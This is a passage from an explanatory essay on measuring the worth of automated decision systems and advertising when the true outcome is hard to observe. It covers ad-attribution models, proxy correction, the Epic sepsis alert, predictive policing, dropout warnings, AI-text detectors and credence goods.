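The data came from 998 large American experiments on Meta's platforms, which gave 2,226 results because many measured more than one kind of conversion. Gordon and colleagues scored predictions for campaigns outside the training data by R², where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than predicting the average for every campaign. The full model scored 0.88, and raw last-click counts scored 0.19. A version of the model using only the facts known in advance scored 0.35. Adding the test group's average result raised this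 to 0.46, and adding last-click conversions raised it to 0.85.

Most of the model's accuracy came from last-click counts, the measure it was supposed to replace. These counts overstated the true effect by a third on average, but they ranked campaigns well. An advertiser who multiplied them all by a fixed fraction would probably have closed part of the gap between 0.19 and 0.88. But the right fraction varies by industry. Last-click counts were 1.2 times the true effect for online shops and twice for travel firms.

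The improvement in decisions was smaller than the improvement in R². Suppose an advertiser counts a campaign as a success if it beats the median for similar campaigns. For purchases and similar results, using last-click counts gave a different answer from the experiment in about 19% of cases, and using the model did so in about 12%. Across all stages and a range of thresholds, the rates were 12% to 20% for last-click counts and 8% to 12% for the model. Most last-click errors were failed campaigns that looked successful, whereas the model's errors were split about equally between false successes and false failures.

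A model of this kind needs many experiments. With 50 results to learn from, R² was 0.37. It rose to 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600. Accuracy also fell when the model had to predict for a kind of campaign that was missing from its training data:

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in training | R² without them |
|---|---|---|
| New advertisers | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Online shops | 0.94 | 0.88 |
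| Retailers | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Travel firms | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Campaigns in 2020, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The figure for small advertisers is based on only 55 results. The experiments ran from November 2019 to the start of March 2020, so the last row covers much less time than it seems to. The model lost a quarter of its R² within about four months. The 2019 campaigns fell in the Christmas shopping season, so the loss may reflect the season more than the model's age.

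The test may make the model look more accurate than it is. The test group's average result helps determine both the prediction and the experimental result it is compared with, so a chance error in that average can make them agree. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem for long-term proxies. They note that even in fake experiments with no treatment, chance differences in the early and late measures are correlated. The remedy is to compute the two quantities being compared from different halves of the users. Gordon and colleagues could not do this with their data, but they argue that the bias is small because the experiments were so large.

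Amazon uses a version of the method in its advertising business, where two of the three researchers also work. The researchers warn that last-click counts may be much less informative for search ads, whose viewers are often about to buy anyway.

### Correcting a proxy with a random sample

A firm that needs only an average can get by with far less data. Suppose its software handles 10,000 customer requests in a month, and the firm counts a request as solved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. By this proxy, 80% are solved. Staff then phone 200 randomly chosen customers and ask. Among these 200, the proxy counts 78% as solved, but only 62% really are. The proxy is 16 points too high in the sample, so the firm subtracts 16 points from the overall figure:

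80% + (62% − 78%) = 64%

The answer is 64% and not 62% because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer apparent successes than the whole month did. This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the model that supplies the predictions. In general,

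estimate = average proxy over all cases + average of (truth − proxy) in the sample

The proxy's errors determine how much the method helps. Say it wrongly counted 36 of the 200 requests as solved and four as unsolved. The standard error is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + 0.174 / 200) ≈ 0.030

where 0.174 is the variance of the proxy's errors. The 95% interval runs from about 58% to 70%. The 200 phone calls alone would have given 62%, plus or minus 6.7 points. Using the proxy as well is worth about 65 extra calls, which is useful but modest. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample, so a million more requests without phone calls would hardly narrow the interval.

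A bad proxy can make the estimate less precise. If the proxy had wrongly counted 60 requests as solved and 28 as unsolved, the estimate would still be 64%, but the margin of error would be nine points, wider than with the phone calls alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to set the proxy's weight. With a weight of one half, the estimate is 62% + ½ × (80% − 78%) = 63%. A useless proxy gets a weight near zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the firm's phone calls.

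The guarantee depends on how the firm chooses the sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that the checked and unchecked cases must come from the same distribution. If satisfied customers are more likely to answer the phone, the 62% is too high, and the correction carries the error to all 10,000 requests. A lender that checked its scores only against the loans it had granted would have the same problem.

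The 64% of requests that ended up solved also include some that customers would have solved themselves. To measure the software's effect, the firm would need a holdout group without the software and would have to phone a random sample of customers from each group.

### When a system is optimized for its proxy

Suppose the firm now rewards its software team for raising the share of customers who do not write again. The team improves some answers but also makes the contact page harder to find. The proxy rises from 80% to 90%, while the share of requests actually solved falls to 55%. Anyone who still subtracts the old 16 points from the proxy estimates that 74% of requests were solved and wrongly concludes that the service has improved.

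This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Silence used to indicate satisfaction because customers mostly stopped writing when their problem was solved. An optimizer can raise the proxy in any way available, and the easiest way may leave the outcome unchanged or worsen it. In a similar example from a participant in the platform workshop, users who return on day seven are more likely to be active on day 60, but a firm that sends everyone a notification every seven days increases day-seven returns without the usual effect on day-60 activity.

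Using several proxies makes it harder for a system to raise them without improving the outcome. Clickbait raises clicks but not the time people spend on the advertiser's website, so Athey and colleagues suggest counting both. A system optimized strongly enough may still raise both without selling anything.

A proxy also becomes less reliable when it is used to pick the best option, even if nobody games it. Suppose a firm tries 100 versions of a product, and the versions' true effects and the proxy's errors are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. On average, the version with the highest score will be only half as good as its score suggests, because part of that score is error. Checking the proxy on a random sample of the versions would miss this, since the average error across all 100 is near zero, so the firm would have to check the winning version itself.

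No fixed interval for recalibration suits every proxy. Gordon and colleagues recommend continually adding recent experiments to the training data and running new ones wherever few exist, for example for a new ad format. Sigerson and colleagues report that a proxy derived from notification experiments can mislead in ranking experiments, and can go out of date even for notifications. A change in the system, its goal or its users is therefore a better reason to recalibrate than a scheduled date, and gradual changes call for continual random checks.

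Smaller changes take larger checks to detect. If the support firm phones 200 customers every quarter, chance alone will often move the measured correction by several points, so the firm could distinguish only a change of about eight points or more from chance. To notice a change of three points, it would have to phone about 1,500 customers each quarter.

A proxy for a late outcome can be recalibrated on a new group of people only after that group's outcomes arrive. A platform can rerun a four-week ad experiment at any time, but people who entered a job-training programme this year will not have a nine-year employment record until 2035. An evaluator who needs an answer before then must rely on how early employment related to later employment among people who entered at least nine years ago.

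## Systems whose correct answer is disputed

Doctors and billing departments define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, differently. When a hospital buys software to detect it, the same alert can therefore be right according to one set of records and wrong according to another. A bank that judges a new mortgage by its first year of payments can eventually check whether those payments were a good guide to default, because everyone agrees on what a default is.

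Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a measure captures the concept its users want to measure. For an automated decision system, the measure is the recorded label used as ground truth. A buyer needs to know whether the system's output matches the label, whether the label matches what the buyer cares about, and whether acting on the output does any good. A yes to one of these questions is little evidence of a yes to the others.

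| System | What the buyer cares about | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Which patients are developing sepsis | Billing codes, or orders for tests and antibiotics |
| Crime prediction | Where crimes will happen | Crimes that the police know about |
| Hiring score | Who will do the job well | Managers' ratings of the people hired |
| Dropout warning | Which students need help to graduate | Whether each student graduated on time |
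| Coma prognosis | Who would wake up if treatment continued | Recoveries and deaths, including deaths after doctors ended treatment |
| Detector of AI-written text | Who wrote the essay | Usually nothing |

### Two definitions of sepsis

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. The AUC measures how well the scores rank patients, and guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

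Sepsis occurred in 7% of those hospitalizations. Liu and colleagues cite the study's finding that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. In 1,000 hospitalizations, the model would raise alerts for 180 patients, about 23 of them with sepsis, and miss about 47 others who had it.

One of the researchers nevertheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Both AUCs can therefore be correct. But a billing code may show only that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, whereas an alert is useful only if it arrives before the doctors notice the sepsis. The Michigan figure was also not peculiar to Michigan,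 since the meta-analysis combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the old version.

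The label is still a problem because it depends on whether doctors suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if an organ was failing and doctors suspected an infection. The researchers inferred that suspicion from an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whom nobody suspects of having an infection never gets the label, so if the model flags that patient and the doctor dismisses the alert, it counts as a false alarm. An alert can also help produce the label it predicts by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires.

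Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but report, somewhat reassuringly, that sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. However, these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't measure how alerts in general affect the label. It is more reassuring that the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded every score that came after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The study did not test whether the alerts save lives.

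### Predicted crimes and reported crimes

Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold police departments daily predictions of where crimes would occur. The company said that a patrol in a predicted location deters crime. If an officer goes there and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented a crime, so a fair test needs locations that officers did not visit.

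The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, asked 38 police departments for patrol records. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, provided enough. Its officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in about ten months of 2018, and the department said even those visits were coincidences. Plainfield had bought the software but hardly used it, so its records were unusually well suited to testing the predictions without their influence on patrols.

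The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a prediction by Geolitica's software as correct if the police recorded a crime of the right type, inside the predicted area, during the predicted shift of about 11 hours. The analysis enlarged each area from 500 to 600 feet square to give the software the benefit of the doubt. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%.

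These percentages make the software look worse than it was, because Geolitica made far more predictions than there were crimes. Plainfield recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in the period. Even if the 5,722 predictions had included each of those crimes exactly once, only 2.4% would have been correct. The share of crimes the software predicted is more informative, but it was also low. It predicted 20 of the 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, and eight of 116 burglaries.

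The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map." For robbery and assault, it probably did a good deal better. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 areas of the size tested, and the analysis covered 297 days. A dart would have matched a robbery or assault with a probability of about

(139 / 297) × (11.25 / 24) / 465 ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05%, so Geolitica's 0.6% was about twelve times better. For burglary, it was two to four times better.

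But police officers don't guess at random where crime will happen. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which 4.5% of the city's blocks accounted for half of the reported crime. Guessing at random among only those blocks would be about eleven times more accurate than guessing across the whole city. If crime in Plainfield is similarly concentrated, the software added little to what a map of last year's crimes would show. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

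All of these figures use police records as the measure of actual crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a 2019 federal report that only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police. It also cites an earlier federal finding that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report a crime than White and richer ones. Software that predicted police reports perfectly would send too many patrols to neighbourhoods where people call the police more often, and a test against the same reports could not reveal the mistake.

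Plainfield's records included alerts from another automated system, ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. The department filed these alerts in a general category with kidnapping and public drinking. When The Markup counted any recorded crime as a match for any prediction, the success rate rose to 18%, but some of those recorded crimes may have been false ShotSpotter alerts.

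Gunshot alerts are hard to verify. Suppose officers respond to 100 alerts and find shell casings or a victim at 20. At the other 80, somebody may have fired and left no trace, or a car may have backfired. The share of correct alerts could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the records don't include shots that the microphones missed. A city could measure those misses by firing test shots at known times and places, but it would still not know what happened at the 80 addresses.

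There is little evidence on whether the predictions reduced crime. In 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrests in the predicted areas were about as frequent on days with a prediction as on days without one. None of the departments could name an arrest that resulted from a prediction. Geolitica promised that its predictions would deter crime, so a lack of arrests does not show that they failed. Geolitica was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and took over its customers but said that it had not bought the prediction code, so the Plainfield results do not show how well SoundThinking's products work.

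### What managers reward

Suppose a hiring score correlates at 0.3 with managers' ratings of the people hired, and those ratings correlate at 0.6 with actual job performance. The rest of the rating depends on things such as how confidently an employee speaks in meetings.

If the score is related to the ratings only through job performance, then

correlation with ratings = correlation with performance × 0.6

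and the score's correlation with performance is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The score is better than it looks, because errors in the ratings have hidden part of its value. But suppose the score comes from a video interview and measures nothing except confident speech. Managers reward confident speech too, so the score can still have a correlation of 0.3 with their ratings, while its correlation with performance is zero.

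The employer sees a correlation of 0.3 in both cases. Collecting more ratings would make that figure more precise without showing which explanation is right. A second measure with different errors would help, such as the number of mistakes in an employee's work. If making few mistakes has a correlation of 0.5 with performance and is unrelated to confident speech, the good score should have a correlation of 0.25 with making few mistakes, and the useless score should have none. With 100 employees, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.1, so this check needs a fairly large employer. It also covers only people the employer hired, so it has the same problem of selective labels that lenders face.

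### Accurate predictions of who will drop out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) had a much better label, because schools record whether a student graduates within four years. From 2012, the state used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance of graduating on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

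Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoff between the labels to test whether the warnings helped. DEWS labeled students high-risk if their estimated chance of graduating, plus a margin of about three points, was below 78.5%. Students just below and just above the cutoff were almost alike, but the state advised schools to help the high-risk ones first. The difference in graduation rates at the cutoff therefore estimates the label's effect. This method is called regression discontinuity.

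The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. An effect of five points would be very valuable, but the estimate is too imprecise to confirm it or rule it out. The state had records on hundreds of thousands of students, but only 1,888 were close enough to the cutoff for the label to be included in the estimate, and a reliable estimate would have required about five times as many. The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff, not to those at the greatest risk.

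A high AUC could not have settled the matter. If schools had used the warnings to help every high-risk student graduate, the predictions would have looked very inaccurate. The AUC may have fallen from 0.86 in earlier work to 0.80 because the model was out of date, because the early estimate was too high, or because some of the help worked.

DEWS also predicted which students would drop out, not which ones a school could help. Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools could have chosen students equally well using only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and poverty. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Their argument depends on help working about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works only for students with a particular difficulty, information about individuals would be more useful, but a dropout score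 wouldn't show who has that difficulty.

Randomized trials of other systems have given mixed results. In 2014, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, and nothing else the researchers measured had changed. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year trial at Georgia State University, which found that an advising programme based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

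The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS from schools in October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the department called this a pause while it looked for tools that better met the needs of staff and students.

### Patients who died after treatment ended

When doctors end life support for a comatose cardiac-arrest patient, the patient's death makes the doctors' prognosis appear correct. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one hospital. Of these, 26% had a good outcome, and another 60% died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery unknown. If all of that 60% had recovered with further treatment, 86% of the patients would have had a good outcome.

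To narrow this range, 38 experts spent 1,032 hours reviewing the 1,431 uncertain cases. Three or four experts at a time heard the details of a case and then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. For 36% of the patients, every expert on the case put this chance below 1%, a threshold that clinicians in an earlier survey had considered important. For 16%, every expert put it at 1% or more. For the remaining 48%, the experts disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

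Elmer and colleagues checked the experts in two ways. They presented 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical expert gave the same answer. They also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and no expert rated any of these patients' chances below the 25% to 50% band. These checks show that the experts were consistent and could recognize a patient who was doing well, but not whether one in 100 patients rated at 1% would have woken up. The experts had also gained their experience in hospitals where doctors often end treatment after a poor prognosis, so they seldom found out when such a prognosis was wrong.

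Shen and colleagues used these estimates to train and test their prediction models. The table shows how much three models with nearly the same AUC can differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25.

| Training | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain cases |
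|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Some weight on experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The first model gives the uncertain patients a much higher chance of recovery than the experts do, probably because 68% of the patients in its training data had recovered. The last model's estimates match the experts' but are much too low for patients who did recover. A family might continue treatment if the chance of recovery is 40% and stop if it is 1%, but no record can show which model is closer to the truth for the patients who died.

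### A detector of AI-written essays

Suppose a school runs 1,000 essays through an AI-text detector. Students wrote 900 of them and an AI model wrote 100. The detector flags 90 of the AI-written essays and 45 of the students' essays.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Written by a student | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A seller could truthfully advertise that a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and clears 95% of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, the detector would flag 135 essays, and 45 of those, or a third, would be honest. If only 20 were AI-written, it would flag 18 of them and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged essays would be honest.

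The teacher usually never learns which accusations are false, because a guilty student may deny cheating just as an innocent one does. Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem. If the errors were random, an honest student who handed in ten essays would have a 40% chance of at least one false flag, but very few would collect several. If the detector instead reacts to a plain or formulaic style, it will repeatedly flag the same few honest students, and a teacher may take the repetition as proof of cheating.

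The school can still learn something about the detector. It can test essays that students wrote under supervision, all of which are honest, and essays that staff generated with an AI model. If those tests confirm the rates of 5% and 90%, the school can estimate how common AI-written essays are from the share that the detector flags:

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

The school then knows that AI wrote about 100 of the essays, but not which ones. Even this estimate depends on supervised essays being similar to homework essays.

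Teachers may also disagree about which uses of AI count as cheating. A student may ask an AI model for an outline, or write a draft and let the model rewrite every paragraph. Tests on essays that are wholly human or wholly generated do not measure the error rate for these cases, which cannot be calculated until teachers agree on the correct label.

### When an imperfect label is good enough

Defenders of such systems can reply that a label need not be perfect to put cases in a useful order. This is often true. Suppose the records miss a share m of the real cases and wrongly include a share f of the others. Then

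recorded rate = f + (1 − m − f) × true rate

If m and f are the same everywhere and add up to less than one, places with more real cases also have more recorded ones. For example, if victims report 41% of violent crimes in every neighbourhood, a map of reported crimes understates the violence but ranks the neighbourhoods correctly.

Police records can rank neighbourhoods in the wrong order when victims in some places report less crime than victims in others. Suppose one neighbourhood has 100 assaults, of which victims report 30%, and another has 70, of which victims report half. The police record 30 assaults in the first and 35 in the second, so they send more patrols to the safer neighbourhood. A survey of victims in both neighbourhoods could reveal the difference in reporting.

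Wisconsin's scores had a similar flaw even though the label was sound. DEWS understated almost everybody's chance of graduating, which does no harm if a school only wants to help the students at greatest risk first. But it understated White students' chances more. Among students with an actual 80% chance, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

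A ranking is enough only when the decision depends on order. A school with 20 tutoring places needs to know which students come first, while a doctor considering whether to end life support needs to know whether the chance of recovery is 1% or 40%. A teacher could reasonably use a detector to choose which students to ask about their drafts, since an honest student loses only a few minutes. Punishing a student based on the same flag requires a probability for that particular essay, which the detector's ranking does not provide.

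## Why buyers keep paying for what they cannot check

A school that never learns which of its AI detector's accusations were false can still renew the subscription every year. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods as a third category in 1973. Car repair is one example, because a driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed the new gearbox. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) count doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers and financial advisors among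 the sellers of credence goods.

One product can belong to all three classes. An advertiser can inspect an ad's design before paying for it and count the clicks afterward, but without an experiment, the advertiser has to take on trust how many sales the ad caused.

### The lemons argument

In 1970 George Akerlof argued that hidden quality can destroy a market. His example was used cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Applied to hiring software, his argument has five premises:

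1. Some systems are good and others are bad.
2. Each seller knows which kind it has, but buyers do not.
3. Buyers know how common bad systems are, so they pay no more than the average system is worth.
4. A good system costs more to supply than a bad one.
5. The seller of a good system cannot prove that it is good.

Suppose a good system is worth $100,000 a year to an employer and costs $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If a quarter of the systems are bad, the average one is worth $80,000, and every seller can cover its costs. If half are bad, employers will pay at most $60,000. The sellers of good systems leave, employers realize that only bad systems remain, and the price falls to $20,000 or less. This happens once more than 37.5% of systems are bad. With many grades of quality, the best sellers leave first, which lowers the average and the price and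 drives out the next best. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applies this "death spiral" to the market for AI systems.

Online advertising has instead grown enormously. Either bad products are rare enough for good sellers to stay, or some of the premises are false. The third premise is doubtful for any credence good. Buyers of used cars learn from breakdowns how common lemons are, but an employer who wrongly believes that three-quarters of hiring systems are good may never find out, and will go on paying $80,000. In advertising, the second premise is also doubtful, because the seller often cannot measure the return on a campaign any better than the buyer can. A seller that doesn't know its product is unusually good has no reason to leave. The fourth premise is weak for existing software, since another copy of a good program costs about as little as another copy of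 a bad one.

Erlei and colleagues tested how well people judge the share of lemons. They paid 330 participants to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each one, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time, and set good systems to be right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. A system picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time if three of the ten were lemons, so most people should have delegated. With nine lemons, that fell to 22.5%, and almost nobody should have delegated.

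Participants who received no information about quality delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. They learned little over the 30 decisions, even though they found out after each one whether it was right. Buyers of credence goods get less feedback than that. The experiment had fixed prices and no sellers who could leave, so it tested only the buyers' part of Akerlof's argument.

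### Similar firms with very different budgets

If advertisers cannot learn what their ads return, nothing forces those who are wrong to change their minds, and we would expect similar firms to spend very different amounts on advertising. Lewis and Rao looked for such differences in industries dominated by a few comparable firms. The table shows two of these industries.

| Firm | Revenue | Advertising | Advertising as a share of revenue |
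|---|---|---|---|
| ETrade (online broker) | $1.3 billion | $167 million | 12.63% |
| Scottrade (online broker) | $0.8 billion | $71 million | 8.45% |
| TD Ameritrade (online broker) | $2.8 billion | $50 million | 1.82% |
| T-Mobile (phone company) | $19.2 billion | $526 million | 2.75% |
| Sprint Nextel (phone company) | $35.1 billion | $673 million | 1.92% |
| Verizon (phone company) | $114.2 billion | $1,563 million | 1.37% |
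| AT&T (phone company) | $127.4 billion | $1,736 million | 1.36% |

ETrade spent seven times as large a share of its revenue on advertising as TD Ameritrade did. Lewis and Rao consider such gaps consistent with their explanation but "by no means conclusive". Spending by phone companies suggests a more ordinary explanation, firm size. A national campaign costs the same however many customers a firm has, so smaller firms need to spend a larger share of revenue to be noticed. The two largest phone companies spent almost identical shares. Size cannot explain all of the brokers' differences, since ETrade was larger than Scottrade and also spent a larger share.

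The comparison is also flawed for fast food, because franchisees own most Burger King and McDonald's restaurants. The companies' revenue leaves out most of what those restaurants sell, although the ads bring customers to them too. Burger King spent 12.9% of this revenue on advertising, and McDonald's spent 3.5%.

Lewis and Rao find the same lack of feedback in the market for vitamins, which has sales of about $20 billion a year. One trial followed 39,876 healthy women, half of whom took vitamin E. The result was compatible with anything from 23% fewer heart attacks to 18% more. At $1 million per heart attack, that range is $192 million wide, or about 90 times what the vitamins cost. Even a trial of that size could not show whether the pills are worth buying, so a customer cannot find out by taking them. Believers and sceptics can both go decades without seeing evidence that would change their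 minds.

### What firms did after the eBay result

Paid search offers a better test because advertisers received unusually clear evidence in March 2013. The *Harvard Business Review*, and then the BBC and *The Economist*, reported eBay's finding that ads on searches for its own name brought it almost no extra visitors. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) used records from the search engine Bing to examine how 1,148 other firms responded.

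The finding applied most directly to firms that, like eBay, had no rivals advertising on their names. Rao and Simonov compared 395 firms that seldom faced a rival's ad with 145 that usually did. After the news, the firms with rivals showed ads on their own names 9.3 percentage points more often than before, continuing an earlier rise, while the firms without rivals did so 2.5 points more often. The 6.8-point gap is about 11% of the average level of brand advertising among firms without rivals. Nearly all of it came from firms with no brand ads at all, rather than from firms that cut back a little.

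Rao and Simonov conclude that 11% of the firms without rivals stopped their brand ads because of the news. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have kept moving together, as they had before March 2013. Some of the 11% may have decided not to start advertising rather than stopped, since the share of firms without brand ads held steady in one group while it fell in the other. Most firms carried on as before. Well-known firms, to which eBay's result should apply best, were no more likely to react than others.

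A firm that doubted whether eBay's result applied to it could have repeated the test by pausing its ads for a few weeks. To see whether more firms did so, Rao and Simonov counted the weeks in which the frequency of a firm's brand ads rose or fell by more than 50 percentage points. About 2% of firms had such a change in any given week, before and after the news.

Many firms already had the information they needed. About 72% of those without rivals had made at least one such sudden change, perhaps because a budget ran out or a new manager arrived. Rao and Simonov compared the weeks just before and after 1,081 of these changes at 282 firms. On average, the ad raised a searcher's chance of visiting the firm's site by 2.9 percentage points. Randomized tests on Bing had found an even smaller effect, whereas a naive count of clicks would have put it at about 40 points. In the last five months of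 the data, firms whose ads had almost no measured effect were as likely to advertise as firms whose ads had a clear one.

### Reasons to keep the brand ads

Continuing to advertise was not necessarily a mistake. In the illustrative figures that Rao and Simonov give, an ad on the firm's own name gets clicks from 45% of searchers at 6 cents each, so 100 searches cost $2.70. If the ad adds 2.9 visits, each extra visit costs

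$2.70 / 2.9 ≈ $0.93

In the same illustration, a click on an ordinary search ad costs 80 cents. A firm that gains a few dollars from an average visitor could reasonably keep paying for brand ads, even though each extra visit actually costs about 15 times the advertised price of a click.

Brand ads can also keep competitors out. When a firm stopped advertising on its own name, rivals became 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise there on average, but for about one firm in twelve the increase was more than 50 points. A rival in the top position takes nearly a fifth of the clicks, so a firm that stops its ads could lose far more visitors than eBay did. The firms most exposed to this threat were the least likely to react to the news, which suggests some of them understood the risk.

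These reasons do not explain why the measured effects failed to predict later spending. If firms had weighed costs against benefits, those with the weakest ads should have been more likely to stop. Noise may have hidden part of the relation, because most firms had made only one or two sudden changes. But the relation was also absent among firms whose effects differed clearly from the average.

Weak feedback does not explain this well, because a firm can count visits to its own website, and visits vary much less than sales do. These firms could have learned a good deal about their brand ads from visit data but apparently did not use it.

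### The manager who reports on his own purchases

Rao and Simonov suspect that the managers who buy search ads have little reason to investigate them. A test may reveal that last year's budget was wasted, and the manager who ran the test may lose part of next year's. Brand ads can also make the rest of the budget look better. Consider 1,000 searches, of which 200 include the firm's name:

| Searches | Clicks on ads | Cost | Cost per click |
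|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with the firm's name | 90 | $5.40 | $0.06 |
| 800 without it | 48 | $38.40 | $0.80 |
| All 1,000 | 138 | $43.80 | $0.32 |

A manager who reports only the last row can tell the finance department that search advertising brings in visitors for 32 cents each. Every number in the table is correct, but most of the 90 people who searched for the firm by name would have clicked on the free link if the ad had not appeared above it.

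Lewis and Rao analyse a similar problem in which a media buyer's bonus depends on what his boss believes about a campaign's return. If the boss can check some results but doesn't know which ones the buyer has, the buyer will report good results and withhold bad ones. A sensible boss discounts what he hears, so even a buyer with honest good news has trouble convincing him.

If this explanation is right, a warning should have more effect when people outside the marketing department can act on it. A finance chief who reads about eBay can search for their own firm's name, see its ad above the free link and order the marketers to stop. But running a series of experiments requires the marketers' cooperation. The Bing records fit this prediction, since some firms stopped their ads but experiments did not become more common. However, the records would look much the same if most managers had never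 read the articles. Rao and Simonov observed firms, not the people in them, so they could not separate the two explanations.

### Convenient measurements, blame and real benefits

Buyers may also keep paying because the seller supplies the measurements. If so, errors should tend to favour the seller, and some do. Google, for example, leaves out lift tests in which a positive effect looks less likely than not. Buyers who can check results for themselves should also buy less, but the firms on Bing had their own visitor records and mostly kept buying. Demanding better evidence can even make buyers more dependent on large sellers. Lewis and Rao point out that only the biggest platforms, and not a publisher the size of the *New York Times*, can offer experiments as large as many advertisers need.

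Buyers may also keep paying because it protects them from blame. A manager whose new employee turns out badly can point to a high hiring score, whereas one who ignored the score has to defend his own judgement. If this is the reason, managers would be expected to buy whatever is customary in their field and keep paying for systems they hardly use. The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, did pay for crime predictions that its officers almost never followed, but the same thing would have happened if it had forgotten the contract. The explanation fits brand ads poorly, because before the eBay result only about half of the larger firms that used search advertising bought ads on their own names, so a manager could have defended either choice as normal practice. Fear of blame explains the lack of experiments better, because managers don't get into trouble for not running a test.

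The simplest explanation is that the product works on average. If so, large pooled experiments should find an effect, and Google's and Facebook's did. But ads can work and still cost more than they bring in. Lewis and Rao calculate that American firms spent about $500 per person a year on advertising, which would have to generate $4 to $6 in extra sales per person every day to break even. They regard this as an open question. A firm's extra sales may come from its rivals' customers rather than from people buying more overall. Each firm could then be right to advertise even if firms as a group would be better off spending less.

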